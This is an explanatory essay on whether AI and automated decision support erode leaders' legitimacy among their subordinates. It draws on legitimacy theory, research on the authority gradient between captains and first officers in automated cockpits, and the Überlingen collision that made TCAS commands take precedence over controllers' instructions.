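# Does AI decision support undermine the legitimacy of human leaders among their subordinates?

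## What makes subordinates accept a leader's authority

A decision support system recommends a decision while a person keeps the formal right to make it. Pilots, doctors, shift supervisors and military commanders all work with such systems, and in some tasks the recommendations are better on average than the choices these people would make alone. Their subordinates can often see the recommendations too. Researchers in aviation, medicine, management and military studies have asked how this affects the leader's standing, and whether subordinates still accept that the leader should decide when a machine seems to decide better. The answer depends largely on why they accepted the leader in the first place.

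Suppose a supermarket shift supervisor decides each evening how many people work the tills and how many restock the shelves. A scheduling system forecasts the number of customers for each hour and recommends a split. A screen in the staff room shows the recommendation beside the supervisor's plan, and the next day it shows how many customers came. After two months, everyone on the shift knows that the system's recommendation usually matches demand better than the supervisor's plan. She still signs the plan, and company rules still leave the decision to her.

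### Competence, trust, legitimacy and compliance

The phrase "losing authority" covers several things that can change separately. Perceived competence is how good the staff think she is at the work, and it has almost certainly dropped, at least for forecasting. Trust is the willingness to rely on someone who could let you down, and it depends on honesty and goodwill as well as skill. The staff may think she is a mediocre forecaster and still trust her to share out the late finishes fairly. But if they found that she departs from the system mainly on evenings when a friend of hers wants an easy shift, their trust would collapse, even though they had learned nothing new about her forecasting.

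Legitimacy is subordinates' belief that a leader is entitled to decide and that following her is proper, even when they think her plan is wrong. A cashier who grumbles that the supervisor has the numbers wrong again, but that it's her call, rates her competence low and her legitimacy high. Conversely, if head office took rosters away from supervisors and she went on issuing them, her forecasts would be no worse, but she would no longer have the right to issue rosters.

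Compliance means doing what a leader instructs, whatever one thinks of the instruction. It is the easiest response to observe and the least informative about whether subordinates accept the leader's authority. If the company put location trackers in staff badges, compliance would probably rise within a day without changing anyone's opinion of the leader.

"Authority" has two meanings that are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a real right to direct others from de facto authority, where people generally obey because many of them believe that such a right exists. Scholars outside philosophy often write "legitimate authority" when they mean the de facto kind. Surveys and observation can show whether the cashiers accept the supervisor, but not whether they ought to, though arguments about the latter influence what researchers expect to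 find.

*Legitimacy as a social process* distinguishes two parts of legitimacy: propriety, a person's own belief that an arrangement is desirable, and validity, the belief that one has an obligation to obey it. It traces this distinction to the sociologists Dornbusch and Scott (1975). A cashier could think that supervisors should no longer write rosters and still feel bound by the roster because everyone else on the shift treats it as binding. A questionnaire that asked only about personal approval would then record a loss of legitimacy even though the cashier's sense of obligation had not changed.

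### Where the belief comes from

In 1959 the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven identified five bases of one person's power over another: the ability to reward, the ability to punish, a recognised right to direct, the other person's wish to resemble or belong with them, and a reputation for knowing better, which is called expert power. The first three mostly come with the job and make up positional power. Expert power belongs to the person and applies only in fields where others credit them with knowledge. A scheduling system competes with a supervisor's expert power, but she still approves holidays, writes up lateness and holds the post. How much influence a leader stands to lose depends on how much of it came from expertise, which differs a good deal between a shift supervisor and a senior surgeon.

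The German sociologist Max Weber would have expected a shop manager to lose little authority if an AI forecast better than she did for two months. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) observed that no system of authority relies only on material interest, emotion or ideals, and that every one tries to cultivate a belief in its own legitimacy. Authority in a modern company is mostly of the type he called legal-rational, which EBSCO's *Power and Authority* describes as deriving from established laws and rules rather than from individual leaders or custom. If employees obeyed the manager only because of her position, an AI that forecast better than she did would matter no more than a cashier who did. But companies usually justify putting someone in charge by saying that the person knows the work. Two months of better forecasts from the AI would weaken that justification,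 even though the manager's formal authority would remain.

In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, argued that an order carries authority only if its recipient accepts it, and that organisations run smoothly because most orders fall in a "zone of indifference". Within that zone, according to Managers-net's summary, employees carry out orders without consciously questioning the authority behind them. A supervisor's order to work on till four instead of till six would usually fall in this zone. If software shows a different allocation every evening, staff have a regular reason to think about the supervisor's order, even if nobody concludes that she is wrong. Barnard also thought that people grant authority to a position largely regardless of the ability of whoever fills it, but withdraw it when the holder proves inept. *Barnard's Regret*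 reports that, nearly two decades after the book, he had come to believe that moral responsibility and accountability might guide people in organisations more powerfully than executive authority does. This later view is more favourable to the supervisor because she, unlike the software, is accountable for a bad evening.

In *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings*, the psychologist Tom Tyler (2005) used data to compare two ways of getting employees to follow rules. One relies on surveillance and sanctions, the other on employees' own belief that the rules and the people behind them are legitimate and fit their moral values. He separates general rule following from voluntary deference, which means following rules when nobody is watching and nobody will find out.

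Steven Blader and Tyler describe two surveys in an article for NYU Stern. In the first, 540 employees in one division of a multinational bank completed confidential questionnaires. They rated their agreement with statements such as "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified", reported how often they followed policies when no one would know, and estimated how likely they were to be caught breaking rules and how serious the consequences would be. Legitimacy and shared values predicted rule-following better than incentives and sanctions did. The second survey covered employees in many American companies and industries, and the researchers also asked supervisors to rate the behaviour of a large subset of them. In the employees' own reports, the pattern mostly held, except that monitoring and sanctions mattered more for plain compliance than legitimacy and values did. A supervisor who lost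 legitimacy could therefore still get employees to comply while they were being monitored.

Tyler argues that legitimacy comes above all from procedural justice, the employees' sense that the organisation makes its decisions by fair procedures. The evidence is good, but it comes from surveys, and employees who already respect the management may rate its procedures as fair for that reason. Tyler notes that not every study has supported the hypothesis, and none of the survey questions concerned machine advice. If he is right, though, the supervisor's standing should depend less on predicting better than the forecast than on whether she gives reasons when she departs from it, holds everyone to the same standard, and listens when a cashier points out that there is a football match on.

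*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) describes three kinds of legitimacy for organisations, which also apply to an individual leader, such as a supervisor who plans her team's shifts. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on subordinates' self-interest, as when her plans keep the queues short and the shifts bearable. Moral legitimacy rests on their approval of the arrangement as right, for instance because they think the person who answers for the shift ought to plan it. Cognitive legitimacy rests on the arrangement being easy to understand and taken for granted, so that subordinates don't think of anyone else doing the roster.

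The better forecaster directly damages the supervisor's pragmatic legitimacy and leaves her moral legitimacy more or less intact. Her cognitive legitimacy is strong only while nobody can picture an alternative. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, distinguish organisations that people accept without examining them from those that people have examined and found proper, and consider the second group less secure, even though it passed. The staff-room screen exposes the supervisor to this kind of examination every evening. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues also cite an older distinction between performance challenges, which concern a failure to deliver, and value challenges, which concern whether the thing should exist at all. The supervisor faces a performance challenge at first, but it becomes a value challenge when someone asks why the shop needs a person to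 make the plan.

### Raz's test, and a machine that passes it

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test, the normal justification thesis, for when people ought to defer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person normally has authority over another if the subordinate would probably do better, by the reasons that already apply to the subordinate, by treating the other's directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Raz adds that directives should rest on reasons the subordinates already have, and that a directive then replaces those reasons in their deliberation instead of being weighed alongside them. In the encyclopedia's workplace example, a subordinate given an instruction by a manager should no longer consider whether some other task would be more efficient, but may still consider whether the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

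The cashiers have their own reasons to keep queues short and to spare one another a miserable evening. Suppose their own guesses would get the split right on 60 evenings in 100, and the supervisor's plan gets it right on 70. They act better on those reasons by following her, so on Raz's thesis she has authority over the split. Now suppose the system gets it right on 80 and everyone can see its plan. The cashiers would then do better by following the system than by following her, so she loses the basis for her authority.

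This is the strongest form of the worry about decision support, because it doesn't depend on anyone's resentment or misunderstanding, and staff would be acting sensibly if they stopped deferring to her.

She could adopt the system's plan every evening, which would bring her to 80, but she would then only be passing on its plans. Or she could override it only when she has information it lacks, such as a road closure, and raise the joint record to perhaps 85. But overriding well is hard. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks. A supervisor who followed that average pattern would score between 70 and 80 and still fail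 the test.

Critics of Raz have also asked how anyone can know when to disregard a directive without reconsidering all the reasons it is meant to replace. He answered that people should watch for clear mistakes and not re-examine the rest. That is harder to do when a screen displays every difference between the leader's plan and the AI's.

Being better at forecasting is not enough to give a person or system a boss's authority. Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people a reason to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them a reason to do something. A doctor's diagnosis and a customer forecast have theoretical authority, while a supervisor's instruction to work until four has practical authority.

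The next gap is accountability. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the benefits of deferring to someone are "reasons of the wrong kind" for that person's authority. His example, as the encyclopedia describes it, is a financial adviser whose client would grow richer by following every instruction. A client who ignores the advice may be foolish but has not wronged the adviser, who has no standing to demand obedience. The point is stronger for the scheduling system, since nobody owes software an explanation. Raz replied that a duty to follow directives need not give anyone the right to demand that others follow them, and that on some matters acting on one's own judgement matters more than getting the best result. In *The Problem of Authority*, he acknowledged that many readers had found his account implausible and perhaps too thin, and he modified parts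 of it while defending the rest.

Comparing accuracy alone also ignores coordination. A shift needs one plan. If three cashiers follow the screen and three follow the supervisor, the evening will probably go worse than under either plan. Raz called the ability to secure coordination a major factor, if not the main one, in the legitimacy of political authorities. But coordination supports the supervisor's authority only while the staff look to her for the plan. Six people who all read the same screen and expect one another to follow it can coordinate without her.

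The system cannot settle disputes about its own recommendations. Cashiers may ask whether the forecast allowed for the football match, or whether short queues matter more than letting a pregnant colleague sit down. Somebody needs the right to decide, and forecasting well does not give anyone that right. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) separates three questions about power: what ends it serves, how its holders use it, and who has the right to hold it. Lazar rejects the view that competence alone answers the third. He is writing about governments and online platforms, and he grounds the right to govern in democratic authorisation, which cashiers do not give their supervisor. But his three questions apply well enough to supervisors too, and the system's better record bears mainly on the first.

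Experience with pre-AI decision support fits this. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, describe a study that New York's fire department commissioned from the RAND Corporation around 1970 on where to put its stations. The study succeeded technically, but political and trade-union controversy drastically reduced its effect. They also describe a large Italian company where the IT manager nearly rejected a sound model for buying software as too complicated for the staff, but relented on learning that it ran on a spreadsheet. These are two anecdotes, one from Tsoukiàs's own consulting work, and neither involves a machine outperforming a leader in front of subordinates. But they show that people can reject good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality.

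### Four rival predictions

The simplest prediction is that authority erodes. Staff who see the system outperform their supervisor come to think she is less entitled to decide, as Raz's test implies they should. The evidence for this would be that staff who can see the performance record agree less that the decision is hers to make than comparable staff who can't, with a bigger drop where the performance gap is bigger. The case would be stronger if staff also stopped deferring to her, when unobserved, on matters the system never touches, such as break times. Lower ratings of her competence would not be evidence for this prediction, because every rival prediction allows for them too.

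Or the leader might gain authority from the machine. Staff who doubt her judgement may accept a plan that also rests on the system's recommendation. Yasseri and colleagues note that authority can attach to machine outputs through delegation and organisational rules, and the person who signs off those outputs is well placed to share in it. If this happens, staff should accept an identical plan more readily when they know that it matches the recommendation. Acceptance should then fall on the evenings when she departs from the system, and fall again if the system turns out to be faulty.

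Authority might also move to whoever operates or configures the machine. Somebody at head office or the software vendor decided how many minutes of queueing are worth an hour of wages. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that informs pre-trial detention decisions in the United States. The chief executive of the company that makes it could tell the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness and so affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. No individual previously had that influence outside the proper legislative and judicial channels.

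The supermarket's cashiers would show that they accept the head-office analyst's authority if they took their complaints to the analyst and treated the answer as final. The analyst's influence over the roster would not be enough to show this. Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer secretly pick a hundred residents as litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. He argues that the town has failed to give them authority because none of them can prove the appointment. Similarly, an analyst whom the cashiers have never heard of has power over when they work, but no authority that they could accept or refuse.

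The last possibility, Weber's, is that AI decision support does not affect rank-based authority. Staff obey the office and will continue to do so while the rules keep it in place. This view would be supported if ratings of a leader's competence fell while ratings of her entitlement to lead, and deference when nobody is checking, stayed level. A study with a few dozen participants will often seem to confirm this prediction because it is too small to detect a change. Researchers also need to look at cases where the leader's instruction contradicts the AI's recommendation, because when the two agree nobody can tell which one staff are following.

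These outcomes can also follow one another. A supervisor might rely on the system's authority for a year by agreeing with it, then find that she has little authority of her own left.

### What a vignette experiment can show

Much of the recent evidence on these predictions comes from vignette experiments, in which people read a short description of a situation and rate it. Researchers randomly vary details of the description, such as whether the supervisor followed the system or overrode it and, independently, whether the evening went well or badly. Because readers get their version at random, if average ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the varied detail caused the difference. Surveys of real workplaces cannot establish cause this way, because supervisors who override the system may also be more experienced or more stubborn, and a questionnaire cannot fully separate the effects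 of these traits from those of overriding. In a careful vignette study, researchers can also ask about competence, trust and entitlement in separate questions, and so detect a change in one without a change in the others.

Studies that ask readers to rate a supervisor described in a paragraph also have clear weaknesses. The reader has never worked for this supervisor, will not meet her tomorrow and loses nothing by declaring her unfit to decide. Employees, by contrast, obey under wages and sanctions, which mattered more than legitimacy for plain compliance in the second NYU Stern survey. Reading one description also cannot reproduce two months of watching a supervisor consult a screen, and any erosion of legitimacy is presumably gradual. Meinard and Tsoukiàs add that many people have no settled view about what is legitimate until someone asks them, so asking may help create the answer.

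Some experiments avoid part of this problem by recording what people do. Yasseri and colleagues describe one by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019), in which participants played a repeated cooperation game with a human or a bot and received true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than humans at eliciting cooperation, but the advantage vanished once participants learned that they were playing a bot. A questionnaire about attitudes to bots would have missed the bots' initial advantage. But a laboratory game lasts only about an hour. To study the effects of years of exposure, researchers have to go to workplaces where crews have long watched a machine and a leader side by side. The airliner cockpit is one of the oldest.

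## 1980 to 2000: computers in the cockpit and the captain's authority

An airliner's captain commands the flight and is responsible for it. The first officer, or co-pilot, is a qualified pilot who works under the captain. The two usually take turns flying while the other works the radio and watches for mistakes, but the captain stays in command whoever is flying. Airlines generally promote pilots by seniority, so the captain was usually also the more experienced pilot and held both positional and expert power.

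The human-factors researcher Elwyn Edwards introduced the term "trans-cockpit authority gradient" for the relationship between captain and first officer, according to *Operational Implications of Automation in Advanced Technology Flight Decks* (1992), a circular from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. The gradient is steep when a domineering captain flies with an unassertive first officer, and may be shallow when two captains fly together. When it is steep, a first officer who notices a mistake may only hint at it, or say nothing.

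Koning (1992), in *The Effects of Automation on Crew Coordination in the Corporate Cockpit*, recounts the worst such case. In 1977 a KLM captain began his take-off at Tenerife in heavy fog while a Pan Am jumbo jet was still on the runway. He was a respected instructor at his airline, and his first officer had little experience on the aircraft. The flight engineer asked whether the other jet was out of the way, but did not press the point when the captain carried on. The jets collided, and more than 570 people died.

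*Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes a less deadly accident in which the crew also had an automated warning. A captain came in to land far too fast, and the ground proximity warning system, which alerts crews to a dangerous approach to the ground, sounded three times. He crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above the correct speed, touched down about halfway along and ran off the end. American investigators attributed the accident to the captain's unawareness of his speed and listed the co-pilot's failure to call out the deviations as a contributing factor. The three alarms did not prompt the co-pilot to speak up, whatever the reason for the silence.

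Accidents like these prompted a new kind of training. In 1979 H. P. Ruffell-Smith reported on crews who had flown full simulated trips for NASA. He found large differences in how they led, shared work and made decisions, and recommended training in those skills. The training became known as cockpit, and later crew, resource management, or CRM. It teaches captains to invite criticism and first officers to speak plainly. John Lauber, one of its early advocates, wanted captains to be clearly in command while encouraging subordinates to take part and object. CRM was meant to make the authority gradient less steep while preserving the captain's right to decide.

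### What the flight management computer changed

Just as airlines were taking up this training, a new generation of aircraft gave first officers something they could be better at than their captains. Older autopilots mostly held a height or heading that a pilot had set on a panel both pilots could see. From the early 1980s, pilots of the Boeing 757 and 767 typed the whole route into a flight management computer, which worked out speeds and descents and steered the aircraft through the autopilot. If a controller told the crew to cross a certain point at 11,000 feet, the computer calculated where to start descending, which pilots used to work out in their heads. The captain could still reject the computer's answer, but the aircraft followed it if nobody intervened.

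Each pilot typed into their own control display unit, a small screen with a keyboard, and could not see the other's entries unless both had selected the same page. In an older cockpit, a pilot who saw which switch a colleague reached for knew roughly what was about to happen. On the new unit, the same keys might change the route or the air conditioning, depending on the page. Lee (1989), of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, thought the new technology was making many long-established patterns of crew communication and decision making obsolete.

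Wiener and Curry had seen other dangers in 1980. They asked whether engineers should automate a function merely because they could, and they worried about poor monitoring, false alarms and fading skills. They also described an airline training manager who had noticed that good first officers became inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the highly automated Lockheed L-1011. The problem became apparent when they moved back to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, and the airline doubled part of their training to compensate.

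In 1985 a committee of the Society of Automotive Engineers, with members from airlines, manufacturers and US government agencies, began collecting concerns about cockpit automation. It gathered more than 60 and sorted them into nine groups, one of which was "maintenance of the captain's command authority". Meanwhile the psychologist Earl Wiener, who co-wrote the 1980 paper, studied pilots moving to the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 for two years and found no loss of self-esteem and no worsening of their attitude to the job. His next study, *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), followed Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines for three years. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener also concluded that the modern cockpit seemed to shift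 authority from the captain to the first officer.

ICAO's 1992 circular sets out how this might happen, in a list of concerns based on observations during actual flights. Because the keyboard is hard to see, the captain and first officer find it harder to monitor each other's work. The division between the pilot who flies and the pilot who monitors also blurs, since both tend to help with the typing when they are busy. ICAO also describes an unintended "redistribution of authority from the captain to the first officer". It arises because some first officers appear to be better than their captains at entering data, and because captains delegate the job to them. Under a heavy workload, a captain may surrender some responsibility to get the task done.

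ICAO wrote that the authority gradient between captain and first officer "may" become "somewhat shallower", and that captains who recognise and use a first officer's better keyboard skills may simply be practising good crew resource management. On that reading, the captain delegates a task but still makes the decision. "Authority" here means influence over what the aircraft does next, which is closer to expert power than to legitimacy.

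The sources for the shift are also less independent than they look. ICAO's list repeats Wiener's 757 findings almost point for point, and Wiener advised the group that helped produce the circular. "Shift of authority" appears again among the crew issues in his conference slides, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*. All three documents are based largely on his field work at two airlines. He was an experienced observer, but the agreement between the documents adds little support to his original finding.

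### The machine or the colleague

Some pilots complained about the machine itself, a frustration that ICAO sums up in the question "who is in command, the aircraft or me?" That complaint is about control of the aircraft rather than authority over the crew, and a first officer could make it as well as a captain.

In one pilot's account from the 757 study, a first officer answered a captain's order by citing the automation. The first officer was letting the aircraft land itself for practice, but it was 10 knots too slow and still slowing, with the nose dangerously high. The captain told the first officer to break off the landing, and the first officer replied that it was an automatic landing. The captain took the controls about five feet above the runway. At the gate, the crew learned that an engine's electronic control had been faulty. The first officer had briefly trusted the computer over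 a direct instruction, as those who feared that computers would undermine captains would have predicted. But the captain's right to take over was never in doubt, and the captain's judgement was right.

In other reports, the captain's rival for authority is a colleague who knows the machine. Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999), by Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses, reprints several from NASA's confidential incident reporting system. One captain had only 35 hours on the type, while the first officer had flown a closely related aircraft for more than a year. The first officer saw that they were too high to meet a height restriction and twice told the captain they looked high. The captain extended the speed brakes, but not far enough, and they missed the restriction. Afterwards the first officer thought it might have been better to say outright that they would not make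 it. Despite having more relevant experience, the first officer had kept to the old habit of hinting.

In another report, the two pilots disagreed about how to program a descent. The captain wanted to tell the computer that the anti-icing system would be on, so that it would start the descent earlier. The first officer preferred to enter a target five miles short of the real one. They spent so long on this that they started down late and crossed the point 250 to 500 feet too high. The report also mentions a minor personality clash. Neither pilot doubted that the captain was in command, but the captain's rank did not settle which method was better.

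In a third case, the captain was flying the aircraft for the first time since qualifying on it, and the first officer had about 1,000 hours in it. Someone had entered the descent in the wrong place, and the crew missed the altitude restriction by 5,000 feet. One account suggested that an experienced captain would have caught the error, even though the first officer was experienced.

In 1998 Milanovich and colleagues offered an explanation that fits this, based on the idea of status generalisation from research on small groups. People treat a visible rank as a sign of ability, so they expect the higher-ranking person to do better even at tasks that have little to do with the rank. If cockpits work this way, a first officer who is quick at the keyboard would gain influence over the typing and perhaps not much else, because both pilots would still expect the captain to know better. The theory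 therefore predicts a smaller shift in influence than the pilots' skills alone would suggest.

These incidents are not a representative sample, because pilots choose whether to report and the 1999 study picked reports that concerned automation and training. The incidents can show that influence shifts, but not how often.

### How large the shift was

The surveys of the period should be a better guide to the size of the effect, though most were on other topics. Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991), by the retired United Airlines captain Harry Orlady, lists maintaining the captain's authority among the controversies about the new aircraft. Orlady drew on two rounds of telephone interviews with pilots who had filed incident reports. The second round reached 92 pilots from 13 of the 44 US airlines, and about a third of the pilots came from a single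 company. The questions covered nearly 30 training issues. Many pilots thought crews needed to talk more in the new aircraft, but a few thought they needed to talk less, because they could read on the display what the other pilot had set.

In Orlady's first round, most pilots thought that keeping up manual flying skills was more of a problem on the new aircraft. About four years later, four in five thought it was not a problem. Some early worries about automation evidently faded as crews and training departments got used to it, and a captain's disadvantage at the keyboard could have faded in the same way.

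The largest survey came from Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, which asked 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region about the advantages and drawbacks of flying advanced aircraft. Koning's survey of corporate pilots, who fly company jets, was smaller but asked directly about the first officer. He mailed questionnaires to 880 pilots and analysed 421 replies. Most questions used a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

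The pilots rated automation's effect on the first officer's willingness to speak up at 4.61 on average, on the "easier" side of the scale. Almost half thought speaking up had become easier, and fewer than one in ten thought it had become harder. They also rated supervising the crew as slightly easier, at 4.66. The average for knowing what the other pilot was doing when both were busy was 4.31, but more than a quarter of the pilots thought this had become harder. They rated changes in the division of responsibilities on a separate scale from 1 (no effect) to 7 (completely changed), and the average was 3.94, a moderate change. One pilot wrote that the first officer was "now holding more of the cards in flight", but added that the captain checked all final entries. Another complained that a co-pilot could easily enter something without telling the captain, because "the fingers are faster than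 the eyes".

This looks like a slightly shallower gradient, as ICAO expected, but there are reasons for caution. Koning reported a return rate of 48.9 per cent, based on the 880 envelopes. Each envelope held three questionnaires, two of them to pass on to colleagues, so as few as one in six questionnaires may have come back. He drew his mailing list from pilots qualified to command these jets, and did not compare captains' answers with first officers'. A captain's impression that the first officer speaks up more easily is weak evidence that the first officer agrees. Nearly nine in ten respondents had also received some crew coordination training, which aims to produce this change, so they may have credited the computer with the effects of the training. Koning stressed that he had collected only opinions.

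His results also differ from Wiener's on one point. When Wiener asked the 757 pilots whether it was easier for the captain to supervise the first officer than in other aircraft, an unusual number were neutral, and slightly more disagreed than agreed. The crews may explain part of the difference, because corporate operators often put two captains in the same cockpit, as Koning noted, and such crews would have a shallow authority gradient from the start.

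Pilots' age probably mattered too. Koning cites a British survey in which pilots under 40 reported understanding the automated systems better than older pilots did. If captains were behind at the keyboard mainly because they had learned on older aircraft, the gap would close as pilots who had grown up with computers became captains. *Transition to Glass* followed pilots at Continental Airlines, most of them moving to their first computerised cockpit, and 99 completed questionnaires on the first day of training, a few months later and about a year after they began flying the 757. These pilots were less apprehensive about automation than those Wiener had studied in the 1980s, which suggests that attitudes were changing. Their main concerns were losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look out of the window.

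In a simulator experiment reported in *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication* (1991), Wiener and his colleagues had volunteer airline crews fly a mission in one of two versions of the same aircraft, the traditional DC-9 or the computerised MD-88. They used video recordings, ratings by experts and by the crews themselves, and questionnaires. The crews performed much alike, and where they differed the DC-9 crews did better. The result is a useful check on the promise of automation, but the experiment compared aircraft and did not test the claim about authority. To do that, an experiment would also have to vary who held the rank and who knew how to use the computer, for instance by pairing captains with first officers in some crews and with other captains in the rest, on both types of aircraft.

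These questionnaires also did not measure legitimacy. Wiener gave the 757 pilots two statements about crew coordination, one on supervision and one on whether coordination was more difficult. Koning asked eight questions on the subject, covering speaking up, supervision, awareness, talk, coordination, responsibilities and training. Neither researcher asked whether the captain was entitled to decide, or whether the first officer would accept a decision that the computer contradicted. The evidence supports a modest shift of influence towards the colleague who could work the computer, probably a temporary one in many cockpits, but it does not establish that first officers came to doubt the captain's right to command.

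### What crews do about it now

Crews must normally follow collision-avoidance commands, but otherwise the response has been to leave the captain in command and make each pilot's computer entries visible to the other. In 1992 ICAO recommended better procedures and more communication between the pilots. Airlines now typically have one pilot enter a change and the other check it before it takes effect, and both call out changes in what the autopilot is doing. Airlines also now call the pilot who is not flying the "pilot monitoring". Whatever their rank, that pilot must challenge a deviation and take control if the other pilot does not respond.

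Training also covers when to stop using the computer. Delta Air Lines told its pilots in 1990 that they must be proficient at every level of automation, and that the pilot is best placed to choose which one to use. A captain who is slower at the keyboard can therefore fly the descent by simpler means, or let the first officer do the programming and check the result. Wiener argued for this kind of teamwork in his slides, writing that "Automation requires more CRM [crew resource management], not less".

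The difference in rank still affects how well crews catch mistakes. Flight Safety Foundation has more recently reported on a review in which researchers screened 673 studies and selected 18 on how crews divide their roles. They attributed the effect of this division on monitoring to each pilot's workload, the captain's and first officer's relative expertise in their roles, and their relative status and authority.

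## 2002 onwards: rules that let a machine overrule a controller or an umpire

Airlines have mostly let captains decide how far to rely on cockpit computers, except for the collision avoidance system. When it orders a climb or a descent, the crew must follow it, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. Regulators made this rule explicit after a mid-air collision killed 71 people over southern Germany on 1 July 2002.

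### The collision over Überlingen

Late that evening a Tupolev Tu-154 of Bashkirian Airlines was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. A DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, where controllers in Zurich handled the traffic.

According to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, one of the two Zurich controllers had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. The other was working at two screens on two radio frequencies and trying to guide a late Airbus into Friedrichshafen. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, without the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes ahead. The telephones were also out of order, so a controller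 in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, describes how it works. The system queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and calculates the time until each one is at its closest. At high altitude, a recorded voice warns the crew of traffic when 48 seconds remain, and at 35 seconds it orders a climb or a descent. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Such an order is officially called a "resolution advisory", which sounds more like advice than a command.

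Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander was flying from the left seat while an instructor supervised him from the right. The instructor was the airline's chief pilot, and the BFU regarded him as the pilot in command, although the airline's paperwork named the commander. Behind them were a navigator, a flight engineer and the copilot. The copilot would have ranked second on a normal flight, but he had no duties that night.

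The Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their display more than two minutes before the collision and were discussing it. With 50 seconds left, TCAS warned both crews of traffic. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. The instructor ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking, and the commander pushed the nose down. At that moment TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

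The copilot objected, telling the others, "It says 'climb'." The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The controller, who knew nothing of the TCAS orders, then repeated his instruction. The instructor acknowledged it at once, and the discussion stopped.

Meanwhile, the Boeing's captain, alone at the controls because his copilot had gone to the lavatory, had followed the TCAS command to descend. Both aircraft were now descending at almost the same rate. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller was dealing with the Airbus and did not hear them. With eight seconds left, TCAS issued a command for the Tupolev to climb faster, and its copilot again pointed out the command to climb. The commander pulled up hard in the last second. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

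### Rank, trust and contradictory manuals

The BFU judged the authority gradient in the Tupolev's cockpit to be reasonably steep, and clearly steep once the instructor had committed the crew to the descent without consulting anyone. It thought that only the copilot had grasped how important the order to climb was, but that he had not been assertive enough to make the instructor reconsider. The instructor was qualified to teach crew resource management, but the copilot had never taken the course.

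Status was probably only part of the explanation. The investigators could not establish why the instructor preferred the controller. He may have had great confidence in controllers, doubted TCAS, or not known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite order. Neither he nor the commander had practised with TCAS in a simulator or ever had to follow a real TCAS order. The BFU assumed that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

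Nobody had time to check the manuals, and their conflicting guidance would not have settled the argument. One passage in the Tupolev's manual called following controllers' instructions "the most important tool" for avoiding collisions, with TCAS as an additional one. Another listed the response to a climb order under the heading "Recommendation to the crew". A third prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which could be read as giving the controller priority. ICAO's procedures left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The Boeing operator's manual was clearer. It told pilots never to manoeuvre against a TCAS order, and they practised this in a simulator.

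The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. They would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source. The Tupolev had descended more than 1,000 feet by the time they collided, so the Boeing would have passed safely above it by staying level. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS instructed, the Boeing would have passed below it.

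### The machine takes precedence

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS whatever a controller said before, during or after the TCAS order. In a letter to its member states, ICAO (2002) reported that investigators of a near-collision over Japan had already wanted stronger statements about following the system when it conflicts with a controller. FlightGlobal reported that the collision showed that countries had been giving their pilots different priorities for such conflicts.

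The European operating rule, which the aviation safety library SKYbrary reproduces in *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, now requires the pilot to begin the manoeuvre TCAS orders immediately, unless it would endanger the aircraft. The pilot must follow the order even if it conflicts with the vertical part of a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. SKYbrary's guidance for controllers, *ACAS*, cites ICAO procedures under which the system's order always takes precedence, mainly because it is based on more accurate and current information.

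The rule takes little else away from the controller. It doesn't affect instructions about heading, and it applies only during the conflict, after which the crew return to the height the controller had assigned. ICAO's procedures had already barred controllers from interfering with an aircraft's path once its pilot reported a TCAS order.

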